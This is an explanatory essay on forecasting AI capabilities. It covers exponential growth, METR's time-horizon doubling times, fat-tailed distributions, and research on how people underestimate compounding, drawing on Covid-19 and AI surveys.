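# Exponential growth and tail risks in forecasting AI capabilities

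## The basic ideas of exponential growth and tail risk

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, and so do many epidemics in their first weeks. Some measures of AI capabilities have followed the same pattern for years. The best known is the "time horizon" tracked by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 that figure doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

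A forecaster with a record of past doublings has to decide whether to expect more at the same pace, faster ones, or a halt. The forecaster also has to consider outcomes that seem improbable but would matter a great deal if they happened. Both questions remain open. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

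### Doubling times and straight lines

What makes growth exponential is that the speed of growth is proportional to the size already reached, which is how the physicist Glashow (2020), in *Exponential Growth*, explains it. A quantity three times as large grows three times as fast. The doubling time is then fixed, and the whole curve fits in one formula:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/D)

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and D is the doubling time. Each time t increases by D, the exponent goes up by one and x doubles. Doubling takes the same time from any starting value, so going from 5 minutes to 10 minutes takes as long as going from 5 hours to 10 hours.

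People often quote a percentage growth rate instead of a doubling time. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the "rule of 72" for converting between them: something that grows x% per period doubles in roughly 72/x periods. A seven-month doubling time is therefore growth of about 10% a month.

Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides of the formula gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. This is why charts of AI progress so often have a logarithmic scale, a scale on which equal distances stand for equal ratios (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of equal amounts. On such a chart exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Kucharski puts the same point without the algebra: the quantity grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly, one per doubling time. One caution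 is that equal ratios need not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

A small difference in the doubling time D can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 5 hours today and we want to forecast its successors' horizon in 24 months. If D is 7 months, the horizon doubles about 3.4 times (24/7), which multiplies it by about 11 and gives around 54 hours, a bit over a working week. If D is 4 months, it doubles six times, which multiplies it by 64 and gives 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

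Both doubling times are close to figures that METR has published. METR found a doubling time of 196 days for the long-run trend since 2019, which it rounds to seven months, and 131 days, a little over four months, for the trend since 2023. Without the rounding, the two-year growth factors are about 13 and 48, so the gap is somewhat smaller but still large. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* converts doubling times into yearly growth factors. A 7-month doubling time gives about 3.3-fold growth a year, and because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, a 3.5-month doubling time gives more than tenfold growth.

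### Four shapes that start out alike

The growth may not be exponential. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point where growth per unit of time starts to fall, and levels off at a ceiling. In superexponential growth, the doubling time gets shorter.

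The table shows four invented quantities that all start at 1 and reach about 2 after one period. The linear one adds 1 each period, and the exponential one doubles. The logistic one has a ceiling of 100. In the superexponential one, each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Periods elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
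| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 | 124 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 | about 11,700 |

Glashow compares a series that adds 10 at each step with one that doubles. Both start at 1. After five steps the linear series is still larger, at 51 to 32, but the doubling series overtakes it at the sixth step and is about ten times as large by the tenth. This happens so soon only because the linear steps are small.

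The other three columns are harder to tell apart. After three periods they stand at 7.5, 8 and 9, and real measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish those values. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729, so the top of the interval is more than four times the bottom. A single measurement that uncertain could not separate the logistic column from the superexponential one even after six periods, although a long run of measurements might. By the tenth period, the highest of the three forecasts is more than a hundred times the lowest.

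METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so when only that part is available, tiny changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That is a fair reason to leave the ceiling out of the fitted curve, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

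### Forecasts as probability distributions

The shape of the growth curve and its doubling time are both uncertain, so a probability distribution is a better forecast than a single number. A distribution divides a total probability of 100% among the possible outcomes.

Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, provides a real example. In January 2026 the longest time horizon that METR had measured was about 5 hours. At a little under two doublings a year, the old trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, thought the trend might have sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with half the probability on each side. Cotra's 20th percentile was around 15 hours and the 80th percentile was around 40. This means Cotra saw one chance in five of ending the year below 15 hours, one in five of ending it above 40, and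 three in five of landing in between.

This forecast is lopsided in hours, since 40 is much further from 24 than 15 is, but it is nearly even in ratios, since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is about 1.7 times 24. Forecasts of exponentially growing quantities tend to have this shape because the forecaster's underlying uncertainty is about the number of doublings, and one doubling too many moves the answer further than one too few.

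The tails of the distribution cover the extreme, improbable outcomes, which here are very short and very long time horizons. Percentiles near the middle barely constrain the tails. Cotra's figures put a fifth of the probability above 40 hours, but that fifth could all lie between 40 and 60 hours, or some of it could extend to 400. Two forecasters could agree on all three percentiles and still differ tenfold on the chance of a 400-hour horizon.

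By 5 March Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 12 is more than half the doublings that the median forecast predicted for the whole year, and ten months were left. The new estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even a final figure above 40 hours would not show that the distribution was bad, because outcomes given a one-in-five chance should happen about one time in five, and checking whether they do takes many forecasts.

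### Thin tails, fat tails and expected value

Distributions differ greatly in how much probability is in their tails. Adult height has thin tails. If the tallest person on record, at 272 centimetres, joins a group of 1,000 adults with an average height of 170 centimetres, the average rises by about a millimetre. Wealth, by contrast, has fat tails. If 1,000 people own $200,000 each and someone with $200 billion joins them, the average jumps to about $200 million, which is far from what anyone in the group owns.

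The writer and statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls the two cases "Mediocristan" and "Extremistan". *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes Mediocristan as the case where no single observation can much change the properties of a large sample, whereas in Extremistan rare events play a disproportionately large part in determining them. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), which Taleb co-wrote, defines the boundary more exactly. In the fat-tailed case, when the sum of many independent observations is very large, it is about as large as the largest of them. For example, most of a very large total loss over a century would come from the worst single event.

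The two kinds of distribution can give very different chances of extreme outcomes. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of landing more than 2 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average is about 1 in 44. For 4 standard deviations it is about 1 in 32,000, and for 8 it is less than 1 in a quadrillion. Under a power law, a common fat-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α), for some fixed exponent α. If α is 2, each doubling in size cuts the chance to a quarter. So if the chance of exceeding a size of 2 is again 1 in 44, it is about 1 in 175 for a size of 4 and 1 in 700 for a size of 8. Someone who had seen only ordinary outcomes could easily mistake one distribution for the other, and would then misjudge the chance of exceeding 8 by a factor of roughly a trillion.

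Tail risk is the risk from outcomes that are improbable but very harmful. The median is useless for measuring it because it doesn't reflect how bad the rare outcomes are. Suppose a warehouse has a 1% chance each year of a fire that costs $2 million, and otherwise loses nothing. The median loss is zero. The expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is a loss of 0.01 × $2 million, or $20,000 a year, all of it from the tail. People who care about rare disasters therefore use expected values, but these depend heavily on probabilities that are hard to estimate. If the true chance of fire is 3%, the expected loss triples, and a few decades without a fire would not settle which figure is right. If the tail is fat enough, there is no finite expected value to estimate, however much data someone collects. This happens with a power law when its tail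 exponent α is 1 or less.

### Capability tails and harm tails

Arguments about extreme AI outcomes often conflate two probability distributions. One is over how capable AI systems will be by some date, or when they will reach some level of capability. Its tails are arrival far sooner or far later than expected. The other is over how much harm AI will cause, and the tail that matters there is great damage. METR's chart is relevant to the first. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is, though people have cited it for both.

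The link between the two is a conditional probability, the chance of harm given a certain level of capability:

P(harm) = P(fast) × P(harm if fast) + P(not fast) × P(harm if not fast)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of very fast progress, a 5% chance of great harm if progress is that fast, and a 1% chance of great harm if it isn't. The total risk of great harm is then 0.5% + 0.9%, or 1.4%. Very fast progress makes great harm five times as likely, though still unlikely, but nearly two thirds of the total risk comes from slower progress because slower progress is so much more probable.

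Forecasters do seem to treat AI capability and the risk of catastrophe separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week exercise from spring 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, most of them forecasters with proven records, and 11 experts who were worried about it. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. For an existential catastrophe from AI by the same date, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed about catastrophe, so the size of that gap doesn't show how much people disagree in general. The agreement on capability is more informative because the organisers didn't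 select for it.

Part of the two groups' disagreement about harm was still about capability and timing. They agreed about one threshold but disagreed about what would come after it. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The rest of the disagreement about harm came from questions that capability trends can't answer: how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Although the sceptics expected slower change, they still put a 30% chance on a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

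The evidence on economic effects is larger and more recent. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, proven forecasters and the general public about three scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists gave it a 14% chance and a "moderate" scenario 47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title. The rapid scenario is thus at the upper end of the range of capabilities they considered possible. If it came true, they expected annual economic growth of only 3.5% by 2050, with the share of adults in the labour force falling from 62% to 55%. These changes are large, but the United States has had similar levels of growth and participation before.

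Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less was about how quickly such AI would arrive. Knowing METR's doubling time exactly could therefore still leave most of this disagreement unresolved. The economists' range of plausible outcomes also widened considerably under the rapid scenario. These findings don't limit how bad the worst outcomes could be, because growth and employment figures are poor measures of catastrophe.

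## How people misjudge exponential growth

A doubling time helps forecasters only if they work out where repeated doubling leads. People who do this by intuition usually guess far too low, an error that psychologists and economists call exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of this research, quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who defined the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". To linearize here means to treat repeated multiplication as repeated addition.

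### Pollution, graphs and duckweed

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria ran what was probably the first published experiment on the bias. In their pollution task, people see an index of air pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and intuitively predict its value five years after the last one. Each figure is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000 if the pattern continues.

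*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that a simple rule described the 1975 answers well. People seemed to multiply by a constant factor, but one that was much too small. If the true factor is e^b, they applied about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. In the pollution series b is 1, so the true factor is e, or 2.72, and someone with a β of 0.2 applies a factor of only 1.22. Starting from 148, five years of growth at that rate gives about 400, which is 55 times too low. Even adding the last year's rise of 93 for each of the five years would give a higher prediction, 613.

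Wagenaar and Timmers found that a longer series of data didn't improve people's predictions of exponential growth. People underestimated the growth whether they saw numbers or graphs. In 1979 the same researchers replaced the numbers with duckweed spreading over a pond, which is easier to picture, but people still underestimated the growth.

A rising statistic can often be restated as a falling one, for instance by giving the land per person instead of the people per square kilometre. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors when they extended falling series, though only about a quarter of those who worked with numbers then got the answer right.

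### A formula for the error

Stango and Zinman (2009) looked for the bias in household finances, using the 1977 and 1983 rounds of the Survey of Consumer Finances, a survey of American households that included a question about interest rates. According to the summary in Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2016), people who made larger errors on that question had more short-term debt relative to their income, held less of their wealth in stocks, saved less and had lower net worth. This is a correlation based on a single question, and respondents were not paid for answering it correctly. In later work, Stango and Zinman found that more biased borrowers had paid higher rates on personal loans, and that the gap narrowed once the law required lenders to disclose annual rates. This makes it more plausible that the bias itself cost people money.

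The economists Levy and Tasoff built a model of the bias with one parameter. They set it out in Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, a working paper whose published version appeared in 2016. A person in the model lets a fraction α of the interest earn further interest and treats the rest as money under the mattress. If an amount P grows at a rate i for T periods, the person expects it to reach

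P · [(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) · i · T]

The model is ordinary compound interest when α is 1, so the person's answer is right, and a straight line when α is 0. In one question, Levy and Tasoff asked about $100 growing at 10% per period for 20 periods. The table gives the model's answers to that question and to the same question over 40 periods. The middle row uses the α they estimated for the median American.

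| Perception | After 20 periods | After 40 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (α = 1) | $673 | $4,526 |
| Median (α = 0.53) | $375 | $977 |
| Fully biased (α = 0) | $300 | $500 |

The median person's answer is a bit over half the true figure at 20 periods and about a fifth of it at 40. There is no error after one period, because nothing has compounded yet, so the bias harms long forecasts much more than short ones.

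We can apply the same formula to an AI trend. If a 5-hour time horizon grows 10% a month, roughly METR's long-run pace, it should reach about 49 hours after 24 months. The median person in the model would expect 23 hours, and a fully biased person would expect 17.

The formula also applies to shrinking quantities. Something that loses 10% of its value each year is worth 59% of its original value after five years, but a fully biased person subtracts 10 points five times and expects 50%. Levy and Tasoff's data fit this pattern, but the two-parameter model from 1975 predicts an error in the opposite direction.

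### Most people have the bias and few notice it

The estimate of 0.53 came from an online experiment with a representative sample of 569 Americans. Levy and Tasoff paid participants for accuracy, gave them a week, and let them use calculators or ask friends. Even so, about a third had an α of 0, and 96% had an α below 1. Neither age nor education predicted α. People with accurate perceptions had 62% more in savings than fully biased people with similar incomes and education, though this too is a correlation.

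In a separate experiment with 96 students, Levy and Tasoff tested whether people know they are bad at estimating compound growth, since those who know can get help. Each student answered 32 questions without a calculator and could earn up to $25, depending on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer. Beforehand, they stated how much they would pay to be given the correct answer. Students without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth another $13.67, but the average offer was $5.70. By this measure, 86% were overconfident, and the least accurate students tended to be the most overconfident.

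The students also offered an average of $4.59 to use a spreadsheet, but it did not significantly improve their answers. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in setting up the problem rather than in the arithmetic. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) similarly found, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic was barely related to how much the help benefited them.

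### Guessing the spread of Covid-19

The COVID-19 pandemic let psychologists ask people about real exponential growth while it was happening. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days.

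In the first study, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their curve was nearly a straight line and they underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. The study tested beliefs about the recent past, so news coverage could have affected the answers as much as any difficulty with exponentials. The pattern of errors still fits the bias, because someone who was just complacent about the virus would have guessed too low on all five days.

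In another of the studies, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses then followed the real curve more closely, and they supported social distancing more than the control group did. But the control group never saw the doubling time, so we can't tell whether the warning about the mistake or the doubling time itself caused the difference.

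The remaining study avoids this problem. All participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half answered immediately, while the other half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, so that each step was one doubling. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high as the first group's (173% higher), and that group again showed more support for distancing and lockdown. Five doublings multiply the starting number by 32, and people apparently find it hard to estimate that increase without going through the easy intermediate steps.

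### What reduces the error

Lammers and colleagues note that most earlier attempts to correct the bias failed, and they suggest that theirs worked because people cared so much about the virus. Experience of fast growth may also make people more receptive. They cite research from Israel in the early 1980s, when prices were rising exponentially. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German study from the pandemic, also reduced the bias with short educational prompts.

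How exponential growth is described can greatly affect how much people underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 Swiss students, none of them in science or engineering, how many cases a country with 974 infections would have after 30 days. Some read that infections grow by 26% a day, and others that they double every three days. These rates are almost identical, and both lead to about a million cases. The median estimate was 15,000 among students who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time, which is still only about a quarter of the correct answer.

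Other students estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. Their median answer was 30 days, which is correct, whether they saw the growth rate or the doubling time. Only 21% of those who saw the doubling time overestimated how long it would take, while 90% of the students who saw the growth rate and estimated the number of cases guessed too low. Most people can multiply ten doublings by three days, and they don't need to picture a million cases to do it.

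METR already follows half of this advice by publishing doubling times. The other half is to ask when AI will reach a given level instead of what level it will reach by a given date. For example, going from a time horizon of 5 hours to one of 160 hours, roughly a working month, takes five doublings. That is 35 months if each doubling takes seven months and 20 months if each takes four. An error in the doubling time changes the predicted wait proportionally, but its effect on a predicted level compounds over time.

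Feedback has not helped people much. In one of Levy and Tasoff's experiments, 82 people planned their spending over six periods with interest at 75% per period. Some committed to a plan in advance and others saw their balance after each decision. In the rounds with compound interest, 36% of the plans made in advance ended in bankruptcy, as did 35% of those made with feedback. By the time people saw how fast their debts were growing, they had usually borrowed too much to recover. Participants also didn't improve from one round to the next.

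*Hidden Skewness*, a paper on growth with random shocks, found that people also misjudge how lopsided the possible outcomes are, and that this error is fairly resistant to feedback. Suppose a quantity either doubles or quadruples each year, depending on a coin toss. After four years it could have grown by a factor of anything from 16 to 256, with a median of 64 and an average of 81. In paid experiments with processes of this general kind, a large majority of participants strongly underestimated the lopsidedness or missed it completely, and they thought the range of outcomes was much narrower than it was. A person with this bias could get the middle of a forecast about right and still give far too little probability to the extremes.

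The evidence on whether graphs help is mixed. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of $100 growing over time, and their later answers didn't improve. Logarithmic scales should work better, since they turn exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. Kucharski recommends logarithmic charts for a similar reason.

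Readers of a logarithmic chart can make mistakes when they convert the height of the line back into a quantity. The editorial *Highlights in psychology* summarises a study by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, who found that people made more errors with a logarithmic scale when describing what a graph showed, but that a linear scale misled them when they predicted where the curve would go. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems. A logarithmic chart of AI progress is therefore useful for checking whether the growth rate has changed, but it gives a poor sense of how far apart two models are, so it seems sensible to print a few of the actual values next to the line.

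### Experiments about AI

The business researchers Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner applied this work to AI in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 article. They argue that two separate biases are involved, exponential growth bias and motivated reasoning, which here means rejecting a conclusion because it is unwelcome. In two experiments with several hundred Americans, they found that people rejected unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, according to the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. The press release itself gets an exponential badly wrong. It quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times comes to more than $184 billion, but the real figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

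Meikle's doctoral dissertation, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), had already tested both ideas. In one study, 455 people guessed without a calculator what $1 in a bank would become after 20 and 40 years, with each person given one of six growth rates. At 10% a year, 61% of them guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50% a year, the figures were 98% and 100%. The right answer for year 20 at 50% is $3,325, and the median guess was $3,285 too low. Meikle concludes that people become less accurate as growth gets faster. Errors in dollars would almost certainly grow anyway, because the right answers get so much larger, but the rising share of people who guess too low also supports the conclusion.

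To isolate motivated reasoning, Meikle did the arithmetic for people. In a study with 802 participants, each chose how much more or less intelligent computers are than humans today and how fast computers improve each year. Meikle then showed them what their two answers implied for 50 years from now. For example, someone who answered that humans are a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improve by 50% a year read that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants went through the same steps with chimpanzees in place of humans.

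On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the result averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth rates of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Poor arithmetic can't explain the gap, since participants didn't have to calculate anything. But the gap is small, and participants picked their own starting points, so the two groups weren't always judging equally extreme claims. Someone could also reasonably reject the result if they think that computers improve by 50% a year now but won't keep doing so for 50 years.

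In a further study, 639 people rated how much they agreed with predictions such as that computers will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Some versions added a benefit, like the freedom to pursue one's passions, and others added a harm, like mass unemployment. Agreement averaged 4.15 when a benefit was added, 3.66 when a harm was added and 4.16 when neither was. People may have agreed less with the harmful versions because they disliked the outcome, but they may also have believed that machines will do most tasks and doubted that mass unemployment will follow. The last study, with 909 people, tested whether the two biases make each other worse and found no significant evidence that they do.

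The dissertation also reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that exponential growth bias makes the public underestimate AI. Ordinary people predicted faster progress than AI experts had in earlier surveys, although Meikle expected them to predict slower progress. Their median date for an even chance of machines that can do most human professions was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test (holding a typed conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's), it was 2030, compared with 2040 for the experts.

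People did underestimate what AI had already done. In September 2017, the median participant expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, but one had already done so in January 2017. They made this mistake because they didn't know the news, and they could have made it even if AI progress had been linear. These studies provide much stronger evidence that the two biases exist than that they explain what people think about AI.

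### The comparison with Covid-19

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, published an essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI "bubble" with the early reactions to Covid-19, when politicians and journalists failed to see what was coming long after the trend had made it obvious. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, used METR's time horizons to make the same comparison in *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness".

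Put as a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People underestimate things that grow exponentially, because they judge by the current level.
2. Covid-19 was growing exponentially in early 2020, and many people dismissed it because there were so few cases.
3. Measures of AI capability have been growing exponentially for years.
4. That growth will continue for long enough to take AI far beyond its present level.
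5. So people who judge AI's future by what it can do today will probably underestimate it.

The experiments strongly support the claim that people underestimate exponential growth, and Lammers and colleagues showed that this held for Covid-19. But the experiments can't support the claim that AI's growth will continue, because in nearly all of them the researchers decide that growth is exponential. The bank pays 10% every year, or infections double every three days, and anyone whose answer is lower than that implies has made a mistake. With AI, a person who expects less than the trend implies may have made the same mistake, or may have done the sum correctly and concluded that the trend will slow down, and we can't tell which from the bias alone.

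Covid-19 was also an unusually good case for extrapolation. Each infected person infected several others, and almost everyone was still susceptible, so there was a known reason for new cases to be proportional to existing ones. The limit was also known, since a doubling every three days from Schonger and Sele's 974 cases would infect about eight billion people within ten weeks. Nobody expected growth to last that long, but the limit was far enough away to ignore over the few weeks that mattered for policy. Extrapolation can fail even for epidemics. Ebola cases also grew almost exponentially in parts of Liberia and Sierra Leone, but Ebola didn't become a pandemic. People remember the epidemic that kept growing, which makes the analogy with Covid-19 look safer than it is.

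AI progress has no mechanism as simple as the spread of Covid, and no agreed limit. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post that compares the two, concedes that the case for continued exponential growth is weaker for AI. But it argues that after such a long run of consistent growth, nobody has a strong enough argument to be confident that progress will level off. The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* is much more critical of extrapolation, calling it "mysticism" when it lacks a causal explanation. It mentions a joke graph from The Economist that predicted when the first 14-bladed razor would arrive.

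That seems too harsh, because a long trend is some evidence about next year even when nobody fully understands it. METR's measured time horizons kept rising in the months after Schrittwieser's essay. But the razor graph is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that knowing about exponential growth bias settles whether the trend will continue. The Covid comparison works best against people who point to something AI can't do today and conclude that AI won't matter for decades. It is much weaker against someone who has seen the trend, done the arithmetic and found a reason to expect a slowdown.

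A forecast can account for compounding and still be wrong because it assumes the wrong growth rate. Cotra's January forecast allowed for compounding but assumed growth that was too slow. By March, Cotra was guessing that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

A virus is also an easier case than AI because infections can be counted, so 2,000 cases are twice as many as 1,000. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that AI capability has no such scale, and compares it to temperature in Celsius, where 2 degrees isn't twice as hot as 1. If that is right, whether AI progress counts as exponential depends on the measure. The same models could follow an exponential on one measure and a straight line on another, and someone who expected the straight line to continue would not be underestimating progress.

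## What AI progress curves measure

The same growth can be exponential in one unit and linear in another. If three earthquakes have magnitudes of 4, 5 and 6, the magnitude goes up by one each time, while the wave on a seismograph gets ten times as tall. Both descriptions are correct, because magnitude is a logarithm of the wave's height. AI capability has no agreed underlying quantity like wave height, so a claim that it "grows exponentially" means little until someone says what they are measuring and in what unit.

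*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), the forum post with the Celsius comparison, points out that sceptics who think AI is "hitting the wall" need a true scale as much as enthusiasts do. Even without one, test scores can usually show which of two models is better.

### Scores that have to level off

Most AI tests measure the percentage of questions a model gets right, which can't go above 100. A score of 10% can double only three times, to 80%, before the next doubling would pass that limit, so no percentage score can grow exponentially for long.

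Suppose a new model takes the same test each year, and the log-odds of a right answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by 2 each year, where p is the share of correct answers. Starting from about 2%, the scores are roughly 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The score rises by about 10 points in the first year, 38 in each of the next two and 10 in the last, even though the log-odds rise equally every year. In the last year, the share of wrong answers falls from 12% to 2%, a larger proportional drop than in any earlier year.

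A flattening test score is poor evidence that AI progress is slowing, because the score may just be nearing its maximum. To see whether growth continues, forecasters need a measure without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean averages logarithms, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours.) About four people typically attempt a task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid timing and uses an expert's value instead, according to Drew Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

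AI agents then attempt the same tasks, with six runs per task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. The time the AI takes doesn't count. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When the chance of success is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

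The table shows the predicted success of an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 at five task lengths, with t in minutes.

| Human time | log₂ t | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |

The 50% time horizon is 128 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the log-odds must be 1.39, which gives a horizon of 26 minutes. At 99%, the horizon would be less than 40 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

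The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. In METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That 5.3-fold increase is 2.4 doublings, so one doubling took a little under four months. METR fits its line to many more models than these two. Because release dates play no part until this step, nothing in the method forces the points onto a straight line, and the exponential growth is an empirical finding.

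A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

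### The estimates and their corrections

METR first published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The table compares doubling times under the two sets, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
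| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because they share data. METR didn't retest any model from before 2023, so the newer figure still relies on the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

For models since 2023, the doubling time got about a fifth shorter, even though the old and new trends cover mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The confidence intervals already allow for chance in which tasks METR used, and the new figure lies inside the old interval. Still, the exact figure of 131 days depends on those 228 tasks as well as on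 AI progress.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to a research note by Alexander Barry of METR (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time. If the newest models lost 20% and the oldest lost nothing, the doubling time for a three-year trend would lengthen by only about five days.

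The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times are all too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves every point by the same distance, so the slope of the line, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks can change the slope.

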